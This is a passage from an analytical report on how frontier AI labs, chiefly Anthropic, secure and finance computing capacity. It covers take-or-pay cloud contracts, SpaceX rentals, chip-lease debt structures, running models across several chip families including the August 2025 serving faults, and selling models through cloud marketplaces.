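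In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a more cautious rule, which is to plan around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of what the company expects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A lab that commits to too little capacity may lose customers to competitors, but one that commits to too much may be unable to pay its bills. A lab that follows this rule will usually be short of capacity and have to rent the rest at short notice.

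The formula also assumes that the lab can borrow. At $50,000 each, the 325,000 GPUs in the first SpaceX deal would have cost $16.25 billion, about as much as Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Few lenders would advance that much to a young company without other security.

### Four kinds of contract

The table describes the usual arrangements, with lengths taken mainly from Anthropic's contracts.

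| Contract | What the lab pays for | Length | Main risk to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | Hours used | Hours or days | No machines available in a shortage |
| Short-term reserved | All reserved capacity | Months, or until one side gives notice | High price; the provider may leave |
| Multi-year take-or-pay | An agreed minimum, used or not | About 7 to 10 years | Demand falls below the minimum |
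| Leased chips in a dedicated building | Chips, building and power, often separately | About 5 years for chips, up to 20 for some buildings and power | Demand falls; fuel costs rise |

On-demand rental suits experiments and small customers, but a frontier lab cannot rely on it.

The best public evidence on the other three is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, together with its amendments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the minimum payments to three hyperscalers, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains the exit terms.

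| Provider | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach that Google does not remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach that Amazon does not remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Serious breach, or for any part Microsoft does not deliver |
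| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, known as a true-up. Averaged over their terms, the three minimums total about $34 billion a year.

The SpaceX figure is a maximum, so adding it to the minimums would be misleading. Anthropic's bill should reach about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is more than the three hyperscalers' minimums combined. But the fixed periods of the two SpaceX agreements end in January and March 2027, and after that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice on both at the first opportunity, it would owe SpaceX at most about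 $19 billion for the months from December onward.

SpaceX has the same right, so it can take the capacity back. Cape Fear Advisors quote a May post in which Musk wrote that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic's". In June, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. The June terms let either side give notice after three months, but Anthropic had some success in delaying this risk, as the October terms moved the first possible date to January 2027.

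Google uses this kind of contract even though it has its own chips and data centres. It pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct, which uses leased chips and dedicated buildings, is the closest Anthropic comes to owning. Anthropic secures the building and its power first and delays most of the spending on chips until it has a better idea of how many it needs and which are best. A building leased today can hold chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD when it is finished. According to Global Data Center Hub, the first such facility opened in 2026.

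Anthropic hopes these buildings will gradually replace the short-term capacity it rents when demand is high. Forlini reports that the company also wants to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all need accelerators for their own AI products and could put those needs first. They can also learn a lot about Anthropic's business from the capacity it orders.

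Very little of this appears as capital spending. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, enough for fewer than 10,000 accelerators at $50,000 each. By 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50.2 billion six months earlier. Broadcom is a major lessor, with chip leases worth $161.2 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

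The mismatch in contract lengths is a weak point. Anthropic leases Broadcom's equipment for five years, but some of its power and data centre agreements last 20. These longer agreements include take-or-pay terms, and where a site generates its own electricity from gas, Anthropic pays the fuel bill with no upper limit. A developer would struggle to finance a gas plant without such a promise. But Anthropic may have to fill the same building with three or four generations of chips before the agreement ends, and it cannot yet know what those chips will cost or how much power they will need.

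### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Some articles give lower totals, including Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion, because they draw on the October filing, which left the full figure blank.

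About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in Anthropic's agreements is less firm because, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Amended*, those agreements either give someone a right to terminate or depend on a condition, such as the provider finding money, a building or a permit. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027. The other $681.6 billion is firmer, but Anthropic generally pays as providers deliver, so a late building would delay payment.

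Under the newer payment schedule, reported by EconoTimes, about $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

The first year looks manageable. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It raised more money by going public in November. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, because the S-1 provided for them to sell shares too.

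Paying for the later years depends on revenue growth. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion from $451.6 billion leaves $381 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. To keep to that ratio, it would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030, three times its current rate. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than that so far, and it could also spend a larger share of revenue on computing for a while. But any further contracts would increase the revenue it needs.

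Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than Anthropic itself has. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It is now offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum for several years, which would shift some of the take-or-pay risk to them.

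### The price of short notice

Anthropic's computing costs rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew even faster for most of that time, and computing costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026.

The ratio then rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. Anthropic attributes the increase to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which "costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It said the loss was mainly due to this short-term capacity and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

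If the ratio had stayed at 48 cents, the quarter's computing would have cost about $1.7 billion less, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion even with the donation charges. Some of the $1.7 billion may reflect greater use of computing for research rather than a premium for short notice. The filing does not give the price per GPU-hour for either kind of contract.

Anthropic does not name the provider of the short-term capacity either. In the same quarter, SpaceX's largest customer paid it $5.03 billion. SpaceX calls this customer Customer B, and Bloomberg has reported that it is Anthropic. The two amounts are close enough that SpaceX probably supplied most of the short-term capacity.

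Despite the loss, renting at short notice may not have been a mistake. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter, and Anthropic needed more machines to serve all of that growth. It might have paid less by signing more long contracts a year earlier, but it did not know then that it would need them.

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare because they come from statements and press reports, without the contract terms that an S-1 provides. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The second figure is the better comparison with Anthropic's $451.6 billion, which covers a similar period, and on that basis the two labs appear to be planning on roughly the same scale.

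Announced totals can differ a lot from what a lab has to pay. An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years, while the minimum in the first S-1 was about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years. Zinner notes that the two figures may cover different agreements. The $1.4 trillion may have included options and plans as well as minimum payments.

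### Borrowing on a supplier's credit

When a lab leases computing hardware, someone else has to raise the money to buy it. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced plans for $50 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, all of it borrowed by other companies.

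The largest part pays for more than 1 GW of Google TPU systems. Investors led by funds managed by Apollo committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle, meaning a company that exists only for this deal. It buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the investors. The racks serve as collateral if Anthropic stops paying.

The investors hold three tranches of debt that are repaid in order, so some take more risk than others.

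| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom earns money when Google's TPUs go into use, so it has a reason to help. It lends nothing at the start but provides a promise called a backstop. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will either take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and then cover what the A1 and A2 investors are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

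Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $12 billion. The A1 and A2 investors would get all of that, and Broadcom would have to pay them the $18 billion they were still owed. The B investors would lose their $4.5 billion. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B investors would get $2 billion back. In practice, the debt should never reach the full amount while the racks are new and unpaid for, because investors release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives.

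The 2.75-percentage-point gap between 5.75% and 8.5% gives a rough estimate of the backstop's value, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI points out that this is an upper limit, because part of the gap reflects A2 investors being repaid before B.

The buildings have a similar arrangement, with Google in Broadcom's place. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. A cloud company, Fluidstack, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Fluidstack pays rent for at least ten years once the developer, TeraWulf, finishes the buildings. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either cover the missed rent and take over the lease or pay toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

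Lake Mariner's lenders still charge 7.75%. Epoch AI suggests that they are worried about construction delays and about the limits on Google's support.

Suppliers also lend to Anthropic directly. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach. Anthropic adds each quarter's interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years at 9%.

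Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion of further financing, and Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, both with conditions. Amazon releases its money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google's offer depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, and Google can defer the payments tied to them. Google's financing is therefore a poor safeguard against a fall in demand, which would cause Anthropic to miss those targets.

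### When a provider cannot borrow

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast frontier AI computing grows. Investors had lent heavily to a project announced when Anthropic was much smaller, and Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone were planning to finance more than 20 GW for frontier labs, including OpenAI, through 2028.

This is good evidence that lenders will finance a fast-growing lab backed by a rich supplier, but weaker evidence about anyone else. Only the $4.5 billion B tranche, 13% of the TPU financing, lacked Broadcom's support. Epoch AI also studied only one lab, whose revenue rose about fivefold in the months around these deals.

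By late October, neoclouds were showing signs of trouble. Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, and predicted that many of the more than 200 neoclouds would fail or merge. SpaceX competes with neoclouds for tenants, so his post is weak evidence by itself. But a week later Anthropic added a warning to its S-1 that some of its providers rely on outside loans or credit support, and that if these became scarcer or more expensive, it might receive its capacity late, at a higher price or not at all.

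Some of Anthropic's contracts depend on whether the provider can secure financing or a facility. The neocloud Nscale has promised only to use its best efforts to find financing. About $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another neocloud, ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility. Neoclouds that depend on one or two customers are especially exposed, because losing a large tenant could cause them to default on their loans even while overall demand for accelerators was strong.

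Musk and Epoch AI could both be right. Lenders may still finance a building if Google guarantees the rent, but refuse if only a neocloud has promised to pay it. If so, tighter credit would favour the largest labs and suppliers and leave smaller labs with fewer providers to choose from.

Anthropic would not have to pay for capacity that a failed provider never delivered, but it would still need that capacity. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX could withdraw all of its capacity by the end of May 2027, while Anthropic expects nearly all of its payments under the conditional and terminable agreements to fall after September 2027. Falling rents make a withdrawal less likely, since SpaceX would have to replace a tenant worth $3.1 billion a month. Falling rents also make it harder for neoclouds to persuade lenders that new data centres will pay for themselves.

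## Which labs run in whose data centres, and the work of running in several

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, but not every frontier developer does. The table shows who owns and runs the machines that eight frontier developers use, with the date of the latest evidence for each.

| Developer | Evidence from | Who owns the chips | Who owns the buildings | Who operates the machines |
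|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and others | Cloud companies and their landlords | Mostly the cloud companies |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, neoclouds, a financing company | Cloud companies, developers, investment funds | Cloud companies; partners at dedicated sites |
| Google DeepMind | 2026 | Mostly Google; some SpaceX | Mostly Google | Mostly Google |
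| Meta | 2025 | Mostly Meta; some neoclouds | Meta, sometimes with investors | Mostly Meta |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | 2026 | Mostly SpaceX | Mostly SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Mistral | 2025 | Cloud companies; Mistral for a cluster near Paris | Cloud companies and landlords | Both |
| Alibaba | 2026 | Alibaba | Alibaba and landlords | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek | 2024 | DeepSeek | Not public | DeepSeek |

Public information about Mistral and DeepSeek is older and thinner than about the American labs, so those two rows may be out of date.

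Of the eight developers, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral run mainly on other companies' machines. Google and Meta rent some of theirs, so most of the eight rely on other companies' infrastructure only if partial reliance counts. Smaller labs usually rent, so a longer list would probably better support the claim that most developers rely on other companies.

The claim fails most clearly for Google, which designs its own accelerators and has capacity to sell, although even Google now rents GPUs from SpaceX. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting capacity at both Colossus sites to another rival, Anthropic.

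Most of the labs that own their machines had another business to pay for them. Google and Meta sell advertising, Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud business, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. xAI was an exception, a young company that built the first Colossus data centre in 2024 with investors' money.

A single site can also have different companies in different columns. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, the developer Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle installed and runs the Nvidia machines, and OpenAI uses them.

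### From one cloud to many

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, when it first invested in the lab. In January 2025 it exchanged exclusivity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new contract before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right too in October 2025. By then OpenAI had contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave, and it signed one with Amazon the next month.

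OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a large investment from Amazon and a wider partnership with the company. Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's models ended the same year, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

OpenAI's spending moved away from Microsoft more slowly than its contracts did. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cite leaked 2025 accounts in which about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, and close to half of its total costs of $34 billion, went to Microsoft. Some of that may have been Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue. That share would be about $2.6 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, so most of the money probably paid for computing.

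OpenAI has continued to add suppliers. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that the neocloud TensorWave will supply it with 457 MW of AMD accelerators over six years. *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* reports that OpenAI is moving away from building under the Stargate name and toward leasing from clouds. Its publisher, Compute Forecast, is a small trade site, but the TensorWave deal is consistent with that account. OpenAI still has its own compute and data centre units, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, reports that their new head, Uday Ruddarraju, used to run infrastructure at xAI.

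Anthropic has never had an exclusive host for long. It was renting from Google and Amazon by the end of 2023, and Amazon became its main training partner in 2024. In November 2025 it added Microsoft and announced dedicated sites with Fluidstack. It added CoreWeave in April 2026 and SpaceX in May, according to Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far*.

By the summer, Anthropic was signing deals with very new companies. *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a deal with Volta, a startup then seven months old, and compares Anthropic's buying to a hedging strategy. Later in August, *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) reported a six-year agreement for a campus in West Virginia that Nscale had yet to build. Anthropic and Meta were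 also reportedly discussing a data centre lease, according to *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

A complete list of Anthropic's hosts is hard to compile because companies disclose only the contracts they consider important. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. Only four were named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings. Akamai, for example, disclosed a seven-year contract that Anthropic's prospectus does not mention.

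### Running one model on several kinds of chip

A program compiled for an Nvidia GPU cannot run on a Google TPU, because the two chips execute different instructions. A lab can reuse the model's weights and mathematical description, but a compiler has to translate that description for each chip family. Google's compiler for TPUs is called XLA, Amazon's for Trainium is called Neuron, and Nvidia's tools are called CUDA. Engineers often write the most heavily used operations by hand for speed, and they have to do this again for each family.

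Labs that run a model on several kinds of chip also have to divide it differently on each. Amazon links 64 Trainium2 chips into one server with about 6 TB of shared memory, according to Converge Digest, while a common Nvidia machine has eight GPUs. A model with 1 TB of weights would leave about 5 TB free for the key-value cache on the Amazon server, but only about 0.5 TB on eight GPUs with 192 GB each. The best batch size will therefore differ too.

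Even a correct port gives slightly different numbers. Accelerators round the result of each step, so the order of additions matters. One common 16-bit format, bf16, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, and it rounds 257 to 256. This means that

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get different totals. The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two candidate tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny change can switch which one ranks higher. The model then writes a different token, and everything after it may differ too.

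A lab therefore cannot test a port by checking that both chips produce identical text. Anthropic aims for answers of the same quality on every platform, which is harder to measure. Its engineers compare versions on benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed, check some answers by hand, and release each change to a small group of servers first.

### Three faults in August 2025

These checks missed three separate faults in August 2025. The routing error described earlier was one of them.

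| Fault | Where it occurred | What users saw | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts sent to servers for very long ones | Anthropic's own API, Bedrock and Google's cloud | Worse answers | From 5 August; fixed on most platforms by 16 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google's cloud |
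| Wrong settings on TPU servers | Anthropic's own API | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Compiler fault in choosing tokens | Anthropic's own API, on TPUs | Badly chosen words | Late August to 12 September | Not published |

Although only a small share of messages was misrouted, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If 0.8% of messages had been misrouted at random, a person who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of being affected.

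The compiler fault is the clearest example of why running a model on several chip families creates extra work. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Anthropic's software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one of them at random. Because the model is spread over many TPUs, the software has to gather and sort results from all of them.

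In December 2024, engineers noticed that this process occasionally dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the XLA compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because TPUs run 32-bit operations faster. As a result, two parts of the program could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the disagreement and took out the workaround because it seemed unnecessary, but the workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt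 could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected its Haiku 3.5 model and suspected that it affected two others. It switched to an exact but slightly slower method and worked with Google's compiler team on a fix. A lab that used only Nvidia GPUs would have avoided this fault but would have had to deal with faults on Nvidia's platform.

The faults were hard to find partly because they overlapped. They produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. And because Claude often recovers from a single bad word, some of the damage did not show up in benchmark scores.

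Rare faults are also hard to detect statistically. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of a benchmark's questions, and a fault lowers that to 70% on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the average falls by only 0.08 percentage points, and a lab would need to run roughly two million questions on each version to distinguish that drop from chance. If it affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 1.6 points, and about 5,000 questions would be enough. Benchmarks can still miss a routing fault of any size if the test questions don't pass through the router that customers use.

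Anthropic responded with a check for unexpected characters and with more sensitive tests, which it planned to run continuously on the live service. These should catch similar faults sooner, but the number of combinations to test has grown since then. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reported a deal that adds a fourth chip family, and SpaceX's first Colossus alone contains three kinds of Nvidia GPU.

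### What several hosts bring, and what they cost

The main benefit of using several hosts is greater supply. No single host could have given Anthropic all the capacity it wanted in 2026, and a lab that can use four kinds of chip can accept almost any offer of capacity. Anthropic (2026) says that matching each job to the chip that suits it also improves performance. Converge Digest describes a rough division, with Trainium for large training runs, TPUs for high-volume inference and Nvidia GPUs for sudden demand. The division can't be strict, since Anthropic uses its more than one million Trainium2 chips for both training and inference.

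Using several hosts has not ended Anthropic's shortage of chips. Nick Patience cites a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude had had work slowed or blocked by usage limits in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of those limits came from the customer's own payment plan, so the survey doesn't measure a lack of chips alone. Anthropic had the highest figure and perhaps the most complicated set of hosts, most likely because the shortage led it to take on so many.

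Using several hosts should also make a service more resilient. It limited the damage in August 2025, when the two TPU faults did not affect Amazon's or Google's platforms. Replacing a lost host's capacity is harder. If four equal hosts each run at 95% of capacity and one fails, the other three would need to run at 127%. A lab already short of capacity would have to turn some customers away or slow its research.

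Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told Lauricella in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that this gives Anthropic a cushion, but a limited one. He distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits. The distinction matters especially for smaller suppliers such as Lambda, which missed a deadline to secure its lease. Patience says this gives Anthropic the right to end its contract with Lambda.

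A lab that can move its work between Trainium, TPUs and GPUs gains some bargaining power because it can threaten to take new business elsewhere. But the threat is weak for capacity the lab must pay for whether it uses it or not. Forlini reports that the orchestration layer that makes such moves possible took Anthropic years of heavy investment. Patience also points out that the hyperscalers own most of Anthropic's capacity and so have a lot of influence over its costs, however many other suppliers it has.

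To get these gains, a lab has to pay for engineers who know each chip family, repeat its tests on every platform, and delay some improvements until they work everywhere. It also has more sites to protect and more outside staff to guard against. For Anthropic in 2026, using several hosts was probably still worthwhile, because each extra dollar spent on computing brought in more than a dollar of revenue. A smaller lab with steady demand might do better with one chip family from two suppliers.

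### When the supplier is a rival

In October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing Anthropic's draft prospectus, that the company was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀？* (張, 2026), *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію* (Сизов, 2026) and *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) repeated the story. None of the three cloud companies appears to have replied publicly.

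The articles all trace back to one newspaper report about one document, so they do not confirm one another. The document was Anthropic's own prospectus, which has to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. The public version that Forlini quotes is milder, warning that the cloud companies "could" put their own needs first in the future.

The rivalry itself is real, since a cloud company with one free cluster has to choose between its own AI products and a tenant's.

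But the cloud companies also gain when Anthropic grows. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is more than twice the minimum Anthropic has agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon would lose a great deal if it withheld capacity. Google is also an investor and has helped finance Anthropic's dedicated sites. Amazon partnered with OpenAI as well in 2026, so it has been willing to supply labs whose models compete with its own.

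A general shortage, rather than rivalry, could explain why Anthropic had to wait for capacity. Google was renting GPUs from SpaceX in 2026, which suggests that it did not have enough for itself. Anthropic's cloud suppliers had a motive to put themselves first, but nobody has published a comparison of whether they served other large customers sooner on similar terms. Without that comparison, we can't show that rivalry contributed to the delays.

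Using several hosts has not freed Anthropic from relying on rivals. SpaceX also competes with it, as does Meta, which was reportedly in talks with the company. Anthropic often has to choose between an experienced host that competes with it and a newer one that does not. The neoclouds are less likely to compete with it, but Сизов reports that Anthropic worries about the limited track record of some outside operators.

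### What a dedicated site changes

Anthropic is trying to get out of this position through dedicated facilities. Anthropic (2025) said its sites with Fluidstack in Texas and New York would be custom built for its own workloads. The lab can choose the chips, network and cooling to suit its models, whereas a cloud company has to design for many customers. Fluidstack also has no AI product of its own that could need the machines.

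Anthropic will not own most of these sites, although headlines call them its "own data centers". At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack leases the buildings and provides Anthropic with deployment and operating services, according to Epoch AI. Another company may own the racks, since Converge Digest expects the AI XPV financing to fund much of the hardware at the Fluidstack sites.

A more recent agreement involves fewer intermediaries. Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop and operate sites and lease them to Anthropic. Funds managed by Macquarie and the Singaporean state investor GIC will own it. According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*, Anthropic has also discussed leasing up to 1 GW of capacity directly from a developer mostly owned by Apollo. A direct tenant can negotiate guards, repairs and access with the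 owner without going through a cloud company.

In a hyperscaler's data centre, the cloud company replaces broken parts, updates firmware and isolates faulty machines. At a dedicated site, the lab must do this work itself or hire an operator. Fluidstack's standard software gives an idea of what an operator controls. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), its Atlas OS program launches clusters and restarts servers, while Lighthouse monitors for faults and moves work off machines it cannot repair. An operator with tools like these has considerable power over the servers, even if Anthropic is the only tenant. It is not public whether Fluidstack uses these programs at Anthropic's sites, or with what rights.

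Labs that use dedicated sites also still depend partly on the cloud companies. A lab running TPUs at its own site needs Google's chips and compiler, so it would still need Google's help to repair a fault like the one in August 2025. And if Google ever used its right to take over the lease at Lake Mariner, one of Anthropic's main competitors would become its landlord at a site Anthropic had chosen partly to depend less on the cloud companies.

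## Selling a model through another company's cloud

The cloud companies that rent machines to Anthropic also sell its models. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic's revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion, so about $7.8 billion came through the marketplaces.

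The three big marketplaces are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. In April 2026, Anthropic said more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock. Claude was then the only frontier model on all three clouds.

### Who runs the model and who sees the prompts

When a customer uses Anthropic's own API, Anthropic runs the service on mostly rented machines, handles the prompts under its own terms and sends the bill. A marketplace takes over some of these jobs, but which ones varies.

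Bedrock takes over the most from the model's developer. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS* lists Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the operator of Claude on Bedrock and as the data processor, the company that handles prompts and replies on the customer's behalf. AWS aims to keep even its own staff away from prompts, under a design it calls "zero operator access", but its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page lists exceptions for some models. The weights also run on AWS's own accelerators, and keeping them secret from AWS is a separate problem.

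On 11 May, AWS (2026) also began selling Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, which is Anthropic's own API with Amazon's login and billing. Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts outside AWS's security boundary, possibly in another company's data centre. The two companies describe their legal roles differently. Anthropic says on its page that AWS's role is limited to billing and identity data, while AWS calls both companies independent data processors in its user guide. A buyer with strict privacy rules would need to ask which description its contract follows.

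Customers of this service have to choose an AWS region, but the region only determines which gateway receives their requests. The model can run in any data centre that Anthropic operates worldwide, unless the customer pays 10% more to restrict it to the United States. Customers can't restrict it to Europe, so prompts sent through an AWS region in Germany may still be processed in the United States.

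During the preview of Claude in Microsoft Foundry, the model ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Microsoft provided only access and billing. Since mid-2026, customers have had two options, "hosted on Azure" and "hosted on Anthropic". With the first, Azure's machines do all the processing, from receiving the request to running the model (Tech Wire Asia, 2026), so the weights must be loaded on Azure's accelerators. But Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes even this version as "operated by Anthropic", and Anthropic remains the data processor.

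| Route | Who operates the model | Where the weights run | Who processes prompts | Who sends the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Machines Anthropic rents or leases | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Machines Anthropic rents or leases, in AWS or elsewhere | Anthropic | AWS |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS; for Fable 5 at launch, Anthropic too | AWS |
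| Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Azure | Anthropic, on Azure's machines | Microsoft |
| Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure, possibly outside Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft |

Anthropic's terms apply on every route. On Bedrock they govern how customers may use the model, and on Claude Platform on AWS they apply alongside Amazon's service terms.

Google sells Claude alongside its own Gemini models and, like Amazon, collects payment from customers. Anthropic got its fix for the August 2025 routing error onto Google's cloud within two weeks, so it evidently had some influence over the serving software there, but that does not establish who handles the prompts. As Foundry shows, the company that bills the customer may not be the one that runs the model, so a buyer has to check Google's data terms for each model it wants to use.

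### How the lab and the cloud company divide the money

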